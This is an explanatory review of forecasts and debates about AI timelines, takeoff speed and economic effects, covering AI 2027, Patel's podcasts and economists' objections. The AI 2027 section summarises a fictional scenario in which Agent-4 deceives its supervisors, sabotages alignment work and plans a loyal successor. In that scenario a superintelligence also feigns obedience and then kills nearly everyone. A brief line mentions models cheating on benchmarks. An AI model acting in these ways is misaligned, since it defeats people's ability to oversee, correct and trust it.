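Aschenbrenner described the losses in a letter to investors dated 24 November. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026), but was still up 88.5% for the year to September because, as Varun notes, it had gained 439% earlier in the year. The fund has stopped borrowing and betting against shares, and is not accepting new money for now.

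The latest public filing from Aschenbrenner's fund shows holdings of $1.58 billion on 30 September, 92% less than three months earlier. Beren (2026) warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* against reading this as a retreat from AI. Such filings leave out private companies, and the fund's largest private investment is Anthropic, according to 晓静. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

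In the letter, Aschenbrenner forecast superintelligence in 2028 and predicted that more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 might end up with limited value. He can profit if other investors come to believe him, even if he is wrong. His fund also owns shares in memory and energy companies, which would benefit if governments treated AI as a race and spent accordingly. But he has put a great deal of money behind his forecast, so he probably believes it. The fund's results are poor evidence for or against his forecast, because it gained from rising expectations of AI spending and lost money by borrowing too much before a few bad weeks in the market.

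## The AI 2027 scenario, April 2025

The race with China that worried Aschenbrenner is also central to *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own research and loses control of the AI it builds. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with three other forecasters, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for readability. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. He and Alexander presented the scenario in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (Patel, 2025), released on 3 April 2025, the same day as the scenario itself.

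Alexander told Patel that company heads kept predicting AGI within a few years without describing the steps in between, so people who knew only chatbots found the idea crazy. Kokotajlo had tried to describe those steps in a 2021 blog post. He anticipated export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million, but stopped at 2026. He had deleted the next chapter because AI in the scenario was starting to automate research by then, and he found the possibilities too confusing.

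### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The leading company in the story, the fictional OpenBrain, uses each model to help build the next. By early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. It is nearly as good an engineer as the best humans, but its research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a below-average OpenBrain scientist.

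Two breakthroughs in March lead to Agent-3. One allows the model to reason in long strings of numbers instead of words, so people can no longer read its thoughts. The other repeatedly trains the model to quickly reach answers that previously took it a lot of computing. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. This makes progress only four times as fast, because experiments still need time and chips. By September there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person, and progress is 50 times as fast.

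China steals Agent-2 in February. Its spies use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers, finishing in less than two hours. By late summer the main Chinese developer is two months behind, so OpenBrain's managers fear they will lose the lead if they pause at all.

Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and its supervisors can check its honesty only in narrow areas. It comes to want to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain gets two warnings, neither conclusive. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment problems, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company and government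 representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain applies a superficial fix and carries on. The resulting superintelligence pretends to be obedient while governments give it factories and weapons, then kills nearly everyone once its robots can run the economy without people. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model with readable reasoning and builds up again. This takes a couple of months longer and produces superintelligence that obeys its owners, but only a handful of people control it. The team wrote the race ending first because it found that ending more plausible, and it recommends neither ending.

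Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at about 70%, because avoiding it would require so many things to go right at once. Alexander put it at 20%. He also thought there was about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as they do in the story, a pace he called Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own.

### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 quantifies Shulman's feedback loop with a "progress multiplier", the number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress a company makes in one month with AI's help. If human researchers alone would need a year to make a set of improvements, the work takes 2.4 months with a multiplier of 5 and about a week with a multiplier of 50.

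The multiplier doesn't apply to computing power, which the authors think accounts for about half of AI progress. If algorithms improve ten times as fast and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast. With the multiplier, progress also reaches its limits sooner. If only five to ten years of discoveries remain at the usual pace, a multiplier of 100 uses them up in 18 to 37 days.

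In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI and with a fixed supply of chips.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
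| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best researcher's whole job | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

A constant multiplier of 5 would shorten the first gap from four years to just under ten months. But the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the AI improves. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the gap shrinks to just under five months. The published simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, partly because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

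The reasoning is clearest for the first multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but that researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. The later numbers are much more speculative. The 80% range for how long humans alone would take to get from the second-to-last milestone to the last is 2.4 to a million years. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100, with a median of April 2028, four months later than in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

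### What Patel contested

Patel asked why people shouldn't start by giving something so strange a 0.01% chance and demand overwhelming evidence. Alexander replied that no starting point is neutral, because a future where nothing much happens requires a long-running trend to stop. That is a good argument against starting at 0.01%, but a continuing trend does not by itself give a multiplier of 25.

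Patel's main doubt was whether more researchers would help. His friends at the labs said that only 20 or 30 people on a core team made most of the algorithmic discoveries. If the number of researchers mattered so much, he argued, OpenAI would be hiring every mathematics PhD from Harvard. He added that people used to say Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons would not have been worth 400,000.

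Kokotajlo agreed, and said the model already assumed steeply diminishing returns to extra researchers. Most of the gain came from AI that thought faster and, above all, had better research taste, which let it learn more from each experiment. With a million fast researchers, the company would be short only of research taste and chips for experiments. This answers the objection about the number of researchers, but it makes the forecast depend on how far better research taste can make up for a shortage of chips. Nobody has measured that for AI that is better than the best human researchers.

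Patel also suggested that AI might need data from the outside world to learn as efficiently as a person. Kokotajlo replied that AI research happens on the company's own servers, so the systems could learn from their experiments as they ran them. When Patel said that models already cheated on benchmarks, Kokotajlo said new ones could be built, though he accepted that the process might go wrong.

Patel then said that a million AI copies would have to discover how to work together, as humans did. People on the savannah 200,000 years ago, he said, could not simply have invented the joint-stock company. Alexander thought that developers could train the copies to cooperate, that they would share goals like ants in a colony, and that they could borrow human management methods. Patel guessed that learning to work together would still take them five years, compared with six to eight months in the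 scenario. Kokotajlo pointed out that five years at 50 times human speed is 250 years of experience. But the copies would have to learn partly from research projects, and their experiments would not run 50 times faster just because they thought faster.

The longest disagreement was about the physical world. Patel said that James Watt and other inventors had developed the steam engine by tinkering, before anyone understood thermodynamics, and that deep learning became practical only after the video game industry had paid for better chips. He argued that a million superintelligences asked to cure cancer in the 1960s might first have had to invent 40 years' worth of computer hardware. Kokotajlo said the scenario did include trial and error in factories and laboratories, only faster. He thought Patel was picking out lucky discoveries and ignoring small companies with a clear plan, such as OpenAI,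 that had beaten larger rivals.

Alexander defended the estimate of a million robots a month within a year of superintelligence. Like Shulman, he started with car factories and the Second World War. American carmakers had taken about three years to reach a bomber an hour and made many silly mistakes. A superintelligence with government support might do it three times as fast. Patel wasn't convinced that humanoid robots were as easy to build as bombers. Asked when robots could keep the economy going without people, he guessed 2040, about a decade later than in the scenario. Kokotajlo said nanobots could take a century without changing the story, because misaligned AI becomes dangerous as soon as it no longer needs human workers.

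Patel wondered why Donald Trump would see a demonstration of a remote worker and conclude that superintelligence was coming. In the scenario, the company deliberately frightens the president to get his help in cutting regulation. Patel thought involving the government would take influence away from the people who cared about safety. Kokotajlo had once agreed, but he had lost faith that companies would use a lead to make AI safe, and now leaned uncertainly towards government involvement. He had also turned against the secrecy that Aschenbrenner wanted, because he thought alignment was more likely to succeed with hundreds of experts sharing their work than with ten inside one company.

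### The complaint about the curves

The best-known criticism concerns the method behind the forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. The horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since.

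In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, objected to the version of the model in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. The blogger argued that the forecasters had little evidence for this shape, that it fitted past data badly, and that a graph they had publicised showed a curve their model had not produced.

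The authors conceded the mistake in the graph and in December 2025 replaced the curve with a real trajectory from the model. They defended the general shape, arguing that doublings had already become faster and that a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Lifland had made some changes in May after earlier feedback, and by July further changes had moved the median back by a year and a half.

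The criticism holds up well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people strongly disagreed about the shape of the curve, which could lead to very different predictions. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This shows that the original model gave weak support for 2027, but not that the date was wrong.

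### Later dates, then earlier ones

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team still considered 2027 the most likely single year.

| Date of forecast | Position |
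|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median is 2028; Lifland's for a superhuman coder is 2030 |
| July 2025 | The model's median for a superhuman coder moves back 1.5 years |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old one did; Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
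| November 2026 | All the authors of the update think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

These forecasts cover more than one milestone. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By 2026 the group defined a superhuman AI researcher similarly, as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

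The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the delay in December 2025 came largely from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved the dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

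The group also compared the scenario's predictions with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they thought the pace was closer to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmarks and data centre construction, while AI's measured help to researchers was only 17% of the prediction. A reply there pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the forecast.

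Nine months after the February grading, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds because of how much AI was helping researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's report on Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task, and able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the forecasters urged companies to do so.

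They tried several methods, and most gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods use the same METR estimate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone could have raised the rate of progress to between 1.24 and 2.6 times the historical rate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the update went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Kokotajlo returned to Patel's podcast later that month to debate Ege Erdil.

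### Who read it

The scenario reached far more people than the episode did. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and video adaptations drew millions of views. The YouTube version of the episode, Patel's *AI 2027* (2025), had about 333,000 views at an undated count, which excludes people who listened elsewhere or read the transcript.

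Newspapers also covered the scenario directly. In launch week, The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) introduced Kokotajlo and the project. In May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper but had not listened to that interview. Asked about a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China might not pause too. His remarks show that the document reached the White House, but not that Patel's episode did or that the document changed policy.

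Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. He had published several more forecasts and policy proposals by then, so the invitation can't be attributed solely to the 2025 scenario, let alone to one podcast about it.

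## Economists and slower forecasters, 2025

Two weeks after the AI 2027 episode, Patel released an interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was misleading. They had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch and had just founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Patel had invested in it. They expected AI to make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, but only after decades of further progress. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose interview came out in January 2025, did not expect explosive growth at all. He was more optimistic than Erdil and Besiroglu about the technology itself. He said a model might regularly beat human experts at hard economics questions within three years, but he thought the economy would be slow to use the technology.

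### Counting the missing abilities

Erdil told Patel that he expected a drop-in remote worker around 2045, meaning AI that could do literally everything people do remotely. By November 2026 he had moved his date for full automation to 2040. Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier than Erdil's. Erdil said there was no trend to extrapolate, because AI had automated so little of the economy that extending the line would give a date centuries away, which he and Besiroglu didn't believe either.

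Instead, they counted the major abilities AI had gained. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about ten years. Over that time AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason, write code and do mathematics, which is roughly one major ability for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently and understand images and sound as people do. He thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power stations and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output.

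At the old rate, three more abilities would take nine orders of magnitude, more than twice what he thought was left. This explains the long timeline, but the result depends on how one counts abilities. Someone who treats coherence and independence as one ability, or who thinks reasoning took almost no scaling beyond what language required, will get a much earlier date.

Patel similarly objected that agency might take little extra compute, since turning a pre-trained model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more and reasoning had seemed to need little too. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and much faster ways of running a model. He expected agency to look simple one day too, after years of similar groundwork.

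They also relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution has had far longer to improve movement and perception than chess or algebra. A person who excels at competitive programming usually has many other abilities that a model may lack. Claude could explain how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in a Pokémon game, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. Erdil expected AI to book flights by the end of 2025, but pointed out that even travel agents spend little of their time on that.

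Later AI progress has weakened some of this evidence. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. Patel's November 2026 essay on superintelligence starts from AI's later success in mathematics. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish a newly released video game it had never seen. The best models now complete the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though these are much smaller than commercial games.

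### Whether thinking is enough

Erdil and Besiroglu doubted a software-only explosion partly because they thought research was harder than tests suggested. METR's research tasks were compact and had clear goals, such as repairing a model after someone had scrambled part of it. Researchers also have to decide which vague idea is worth pursuing.

Their other reason was that better software seemed to depend on more computing power. Besiroglu said that ordinary software became about 30% more efficient each year, roughly in line with hardware. AI algorithms had started improving faster at about the time developers began scaling up compute faster. Most of the important discoveries came from labs with many chips. Many of these discoveries were ways of using chips better, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

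Patel wasn't convinced that more compute had caused the better algorithms, since OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind with much less compute. He cited a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI researchers said they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. Erdil answered that one researcher with few chips can still benefit from discoveries by others who have more. Nobody has seen what would happen if the whole industry lost that much compute.

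Besiroglu accepted that if AGI arrived in 2027, a software-only singularity would be quite likely. AGI that early would mean software had improved very quickly without much more hardware. Their doubts about a fast takeoff therefore depend partly on their long timelines.

### A worked bottleneck

Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one half, so that neither can easily replace the other. The formula economists usually use then becomes:

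research output = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/labour)

With one unit each of labour and compute, output is 1. If compute stays at 1, raising labour to 10 increases output to about 1.8, while raising it to 1,000 gives 2 ÷ 1.001, or just under 2, so most of the gain comes early. Similarly, if a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, faster researchers can eliminate the first six months, but the experiments still take just as long.

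A higher elasticity greatly changes the result because researchers can then make up for missing experiments, for example by designing better ones. At an elasticity of exactly 1, output grows with the square root of labour and has no ceiling.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
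| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | About 330 | None |

The value of 0.71 is close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Epoch had used to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. The highest value is the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies. Their other estimate is about zero.

Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the manufacturing figure is a poor guide. Studies of this kind often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making workers smarter. He thinks an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 is most likely, which would let research accelerate a great deal before the shortage of chips mattered much. He gives a 10–40% chance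 that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

Patel had raised another problem with holding compute fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This helps less if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. But Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a very tight bottleneck, although the growing number of researchers may have hidden a milder one.

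### Growth of 30% a year

Once AI can do people's jobs, Erdil and Besiroglu expect the economy to grow by about 30% a year instead of 3%, doubling in under three years instead of about 23.

Besiroglu's calculation starts with Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and, by some estimates, could do roughly as many calculations a second as the human brain. With software as efficient as the brain's, one chip could do work worth $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within a year. If owners spent the income on more chips, the AI workforce could double about once a year. The calculation leaves out electricity and buildings, and it assumes that AI workers could keep earning human wages as their numbers grew. But it shows why growth could be much faster when companies can manufacture workers.

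They thought this growth would come from the whole economy. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion", even though law, finance, farming and transport had changed as well. Erdil gave the example of the light bulb. Thomas Edison had to test many filaments to find a durable, efficient one, then build power stations and lines because American homes had no electricity. In their view, AI would speed up growth by increasing labour, capital and data together. China's economy had grown by 10% a year with a huge increase in capital but no comparable increase in workers.

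Patel suggested that AI could skip most of this by building a city of robot factories in the desert. Erdil found that more plausible than a software-only singularity, but thought AI would do better to use existing supply chains. The chip industry alone needs materials from all over the world, and wide use of AI would provide data for learning new skills.

### Half a percentage point

Cowen told Patel that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. His first reason was cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, they can pay higher wages. Slower industries then have to raise wages too, which makes their services more expensive. Cowen adds in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that less productive sectors therefore tend to become a larger share of the economy.

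He guessed that government made up about 18% of the American economy, healthcare nearly 20% and education 6–7%. Including non-profit organisations, he estimated that the slow sectors made up about half of the economy. He thought replacing organisations that failed to use AI might take 30 years. If the slow half stood still, the other half would have to grow by 60% in a year for the whole economy to grow by 30%.

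Patel objected that AI could supply a thousand times as many workers to every barbershop and restaurant, not just to Google. Cowen replied that more intelligence would make everything else scarcer by comparison. He noted that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although plenty of people know how to provide it. AI might halve drug development time, but drugs would still have to go through clinical trials and regulation. Energy would be another constraint. Asked for specific bottlenecks, he pointed to the people in the audience. He expected people to resist once AI began to change the world they had prepared their children for.

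Patel also asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled. Cowen wasn't sure the growth rate would noticeably change, though he agreed that the world could not have become this rich with a tenth of its population. He said that shrinking can destroy an economy or a company, but growing doesn't bring proportional benefits. This is possible, but he gave little reason to think the benefits would be so small.

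Patel thought China was a better example because it showed that institutions could absorb change fast enough to sustain 10% growth for decades. Cowen answered that China had started from an income of about $200 a person. It could also adopt technology that richer countries had already developed, which the leading economies cannot do.

Cowen said an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would transform the world over 30 or 40 years, even if nobody noticed it in any single year. It would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, and 22% larger after 40. That is a lot of money, but a modest effect for a technology he expected to be as capable as human experts.

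In April, Besiroglu told Patel that he agreed about cost disease but that it did not imply any particular growth rate. He said economists would have to specify which tasks AI could not do, how much of the economy those tasks made up and how much they would hold back the rest. Erdil added that workers displaced by AI could move into the remaining jobs. If robots lagged, for instance, software engineers might do well-paid physical work.

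This is a strong reply if the slow sectors are small. Cowen thought they were half the economy, so it matters whether hospitals, schools and governments would let AI do most of their work. Erdil thought huge profits and competition between countries would push them to allow it. He still considered regulation the strongest argument against explosive growth, and said a 10–20% chance that worldwide restrictions would prevent it was reasonable.

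### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and Patel consider what would happen to inequality once machines could replace labour. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past because, as capital accumulates, the return on it falls and wages rise. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that can work without people would stop this from happening, and nearly all income would eventually go to the robots' owners.

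In their essay, Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that income inequality could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing equipment that makes their workers more productive.

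Their remedy is a progressive tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would slow growth, and they want it to be global because owners could otherwise invest elsewhere. An investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would have twice as much there as in a high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

The economist Brian Albrecht objected that capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share would fall to zero only if people had no advantage left in any task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Investors would keep adding capital only while returns covered their losses from machines wearing out or becoming obsolete and rewarded them for waiting. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so capital's share might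 settle at 60% or 70%. Until then, a tax that discouraged investment would leave workers with less equipment and lower wages.

This is a good argument against introducing the tax early. It is weaker against the essay's main scenario, because Trammell and Patel assume full automation and make no claim about when it will happen. Even a 70% share for capital would greatly increase inequality if ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now.

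### Growth, jobs and productivity in 2026

By late 2026 no major economy was growing by close to 20% or 30% a year, and AI had not caused mass unemployment. These facts do little to show whose forecast was right. Erdil and Besiroglu expected explosive growth only after AI could replace workers across the economy, and the half a percentage point Cowen expected AI to add to annual growth is smaller than growth's usual variation from year to year. Spending on data centres also adds to output before AI makes anyone more productive, so a year of strong growth would not prove Cowen wrong. Growth of 10%, the test that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed for AGI, would be much easier to recognise.

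Employment is no better a test, because Cowen expects full employment "pretty much forever", and Erdil and Besiroglu think displaced workers could find other jobs and wages could stay high for some time.

The clearest signs of change come from AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a large change, but Anthropic is a digital business whose staff know AI unusually well. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills used in AI research without getting much better at most other valuable work. In that case, Erdil and Besiroglu could be wrong about a software explosion, and economic growth could still be as slow as Cowen predicted.

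## The host's case that models cannot learn on the job, 2025

Cowen thought AI would spread slowly because organisations resist change, whereas Patel thought the models themselves were the obstacle. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on 2 June 2025, Patel (2025) wrote that large companies weren't rebuilding their work around language models because it was hard to get the models to do ordinary human work. He thought the main reason was that models lack continual learning, so they start every session with the abilities they had at release. Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever made related points on his podcast that autumn.

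### The saxophone lesson

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these short, text-only jobs should have suited the models well. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, because a person could learn what he liked.

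Patel compared the problem to teaching a child the saxophone. Normally the child blows into it, listens and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play Charlie Parker from those notes. Patel thought no notes would ever be good enough, yet users teach language models the same way, by improving the prompt for a model that has never practised the task.

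Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's first few paragraphs and showed it his version, its next suggestions were better. The improvement came from text in the context window and was lost when the session ended, because the model's weights had not changed.

Coding agents work around this by summarising a long session and continuing from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would then undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for it. Notes contain only what the writer thought worth recording, and much of what a skilled worker knows is hard to put into words. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, changes the weights, but someone has to set up the training and decide how to score the results for each small part of a job. Patel's editors improved without any of this, by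 noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

### Even bets on 2028 and 2032

Patel named two dates he would bet on at even odds, one for computer use and one for learning at work. He made more forecasts in December.

| Patel's forecast | Date or odds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and invoices | 50% by 2028 | Open |
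| AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 | Open |
| White-collar jobs lost if AI progress had stopped in June 2025 | Under 25% | Untestable, since progress continued |
| A lab releases an early form of continual learning | "Probably" 2026 | Hard to score, as he didn't say what would count |
| AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work | 2030 | Open |

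He gave three reasons why AI would not be able to do taxes until 2028. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes each training attempt expensive. There was no stock of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Even simple ideas take a long time to get working, and he cited the two years between GPT-4 and o1 as an example, though the gap was actually 18 months.

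Agents have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Tax work also requires noticing what the client hasn't asked about. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, includes a homeowner who moved out in August 2024 and asks whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not warn her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027. An omission like this would make a business owner keep the accountant, though one example can't settle the 2028 bet.

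Patel also thought AGI could arrive across a very wide range of dates. Like Shulman, he thought training compute could not keep growing so fast for long. He put the limit at 2030, so AGI was most likely to arrive this decade, with a much lower chance in each later year. Even in June 2025, he considered misaligned superintelligence in 2028 entirely plausible, and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

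### Training one skill at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) drew a new argument from how the labs spend their money. He described an industry of companies that build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as navigating a website or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use.

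He illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes people valuable, which is that a person can do a hundred such things in a day after a little explanation. He argued that nobody wants to build one training programme for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task.

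Patel accepted that it is efficient to train a model once to use a browser and give every copy the skill. He objected that most jobs also require company-specific knowledge. That seems right, but he was wrong to treat pointless training and distant AGI as the only two possibilities. A lab could expect human-like learning in three years and still teach its models Excel now, because it needs customers to pay for the research in the meantime. The spending is good evidence of what models could not do in 2025, but weaker evidence of what the labs expected by 2030.

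Some people explained AI companies' modest revenue by saying that new technology takes time to spread. Patel called this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He borrowed AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away and that AGI could do the same. Patel reasoned that an AI worker should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of risking an unknown hire.

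Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thought companies would pay trillions for real AGI. He said the labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude below those wages. This exaggerated the gap, since OpenAI alone expected to end 2025 with revenue of more than $20 billion a year, about three orders of magnitude below $20 trillion. More importantly, the comparison with immigrants applies only to AI as versatile as a person. Low revenue shows that the models of 2025 weren't that versatile, which few people disputed, but it can't show how much more companies could have done with them.

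Patel said that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Models had since gained general understanding and reasoning, which he had once thought would be enough for AGI, but the jobs were still there. He concluded that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow, and now set the standard at completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected to find more missing abilities by 2030.

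It is reasonable to drop a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, but someone who can always name another missing ability never has to admit being wrong. Patel partly avoided this problem by tying his definition to jobs and revenue, which other people can check. He summarized 2025 by saying that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted.

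**Scaling reinforcement learning.** Models had improved along a smooth curve as pre-training compute grew by many orders of magnitude. Patel complained that people used this record to justify optimism about reinforcement learning, for which nobody had published a comparable curve. He cited Toby Ord's rough estimate, based on OpenAI's charts, that matching the gain from a new GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Models improved a great deal over the next year, though no company could have paid for a millionfold increase in that time. Either the estimate was too pessimistic or much of the improvement came from better methods and other kinds of training.

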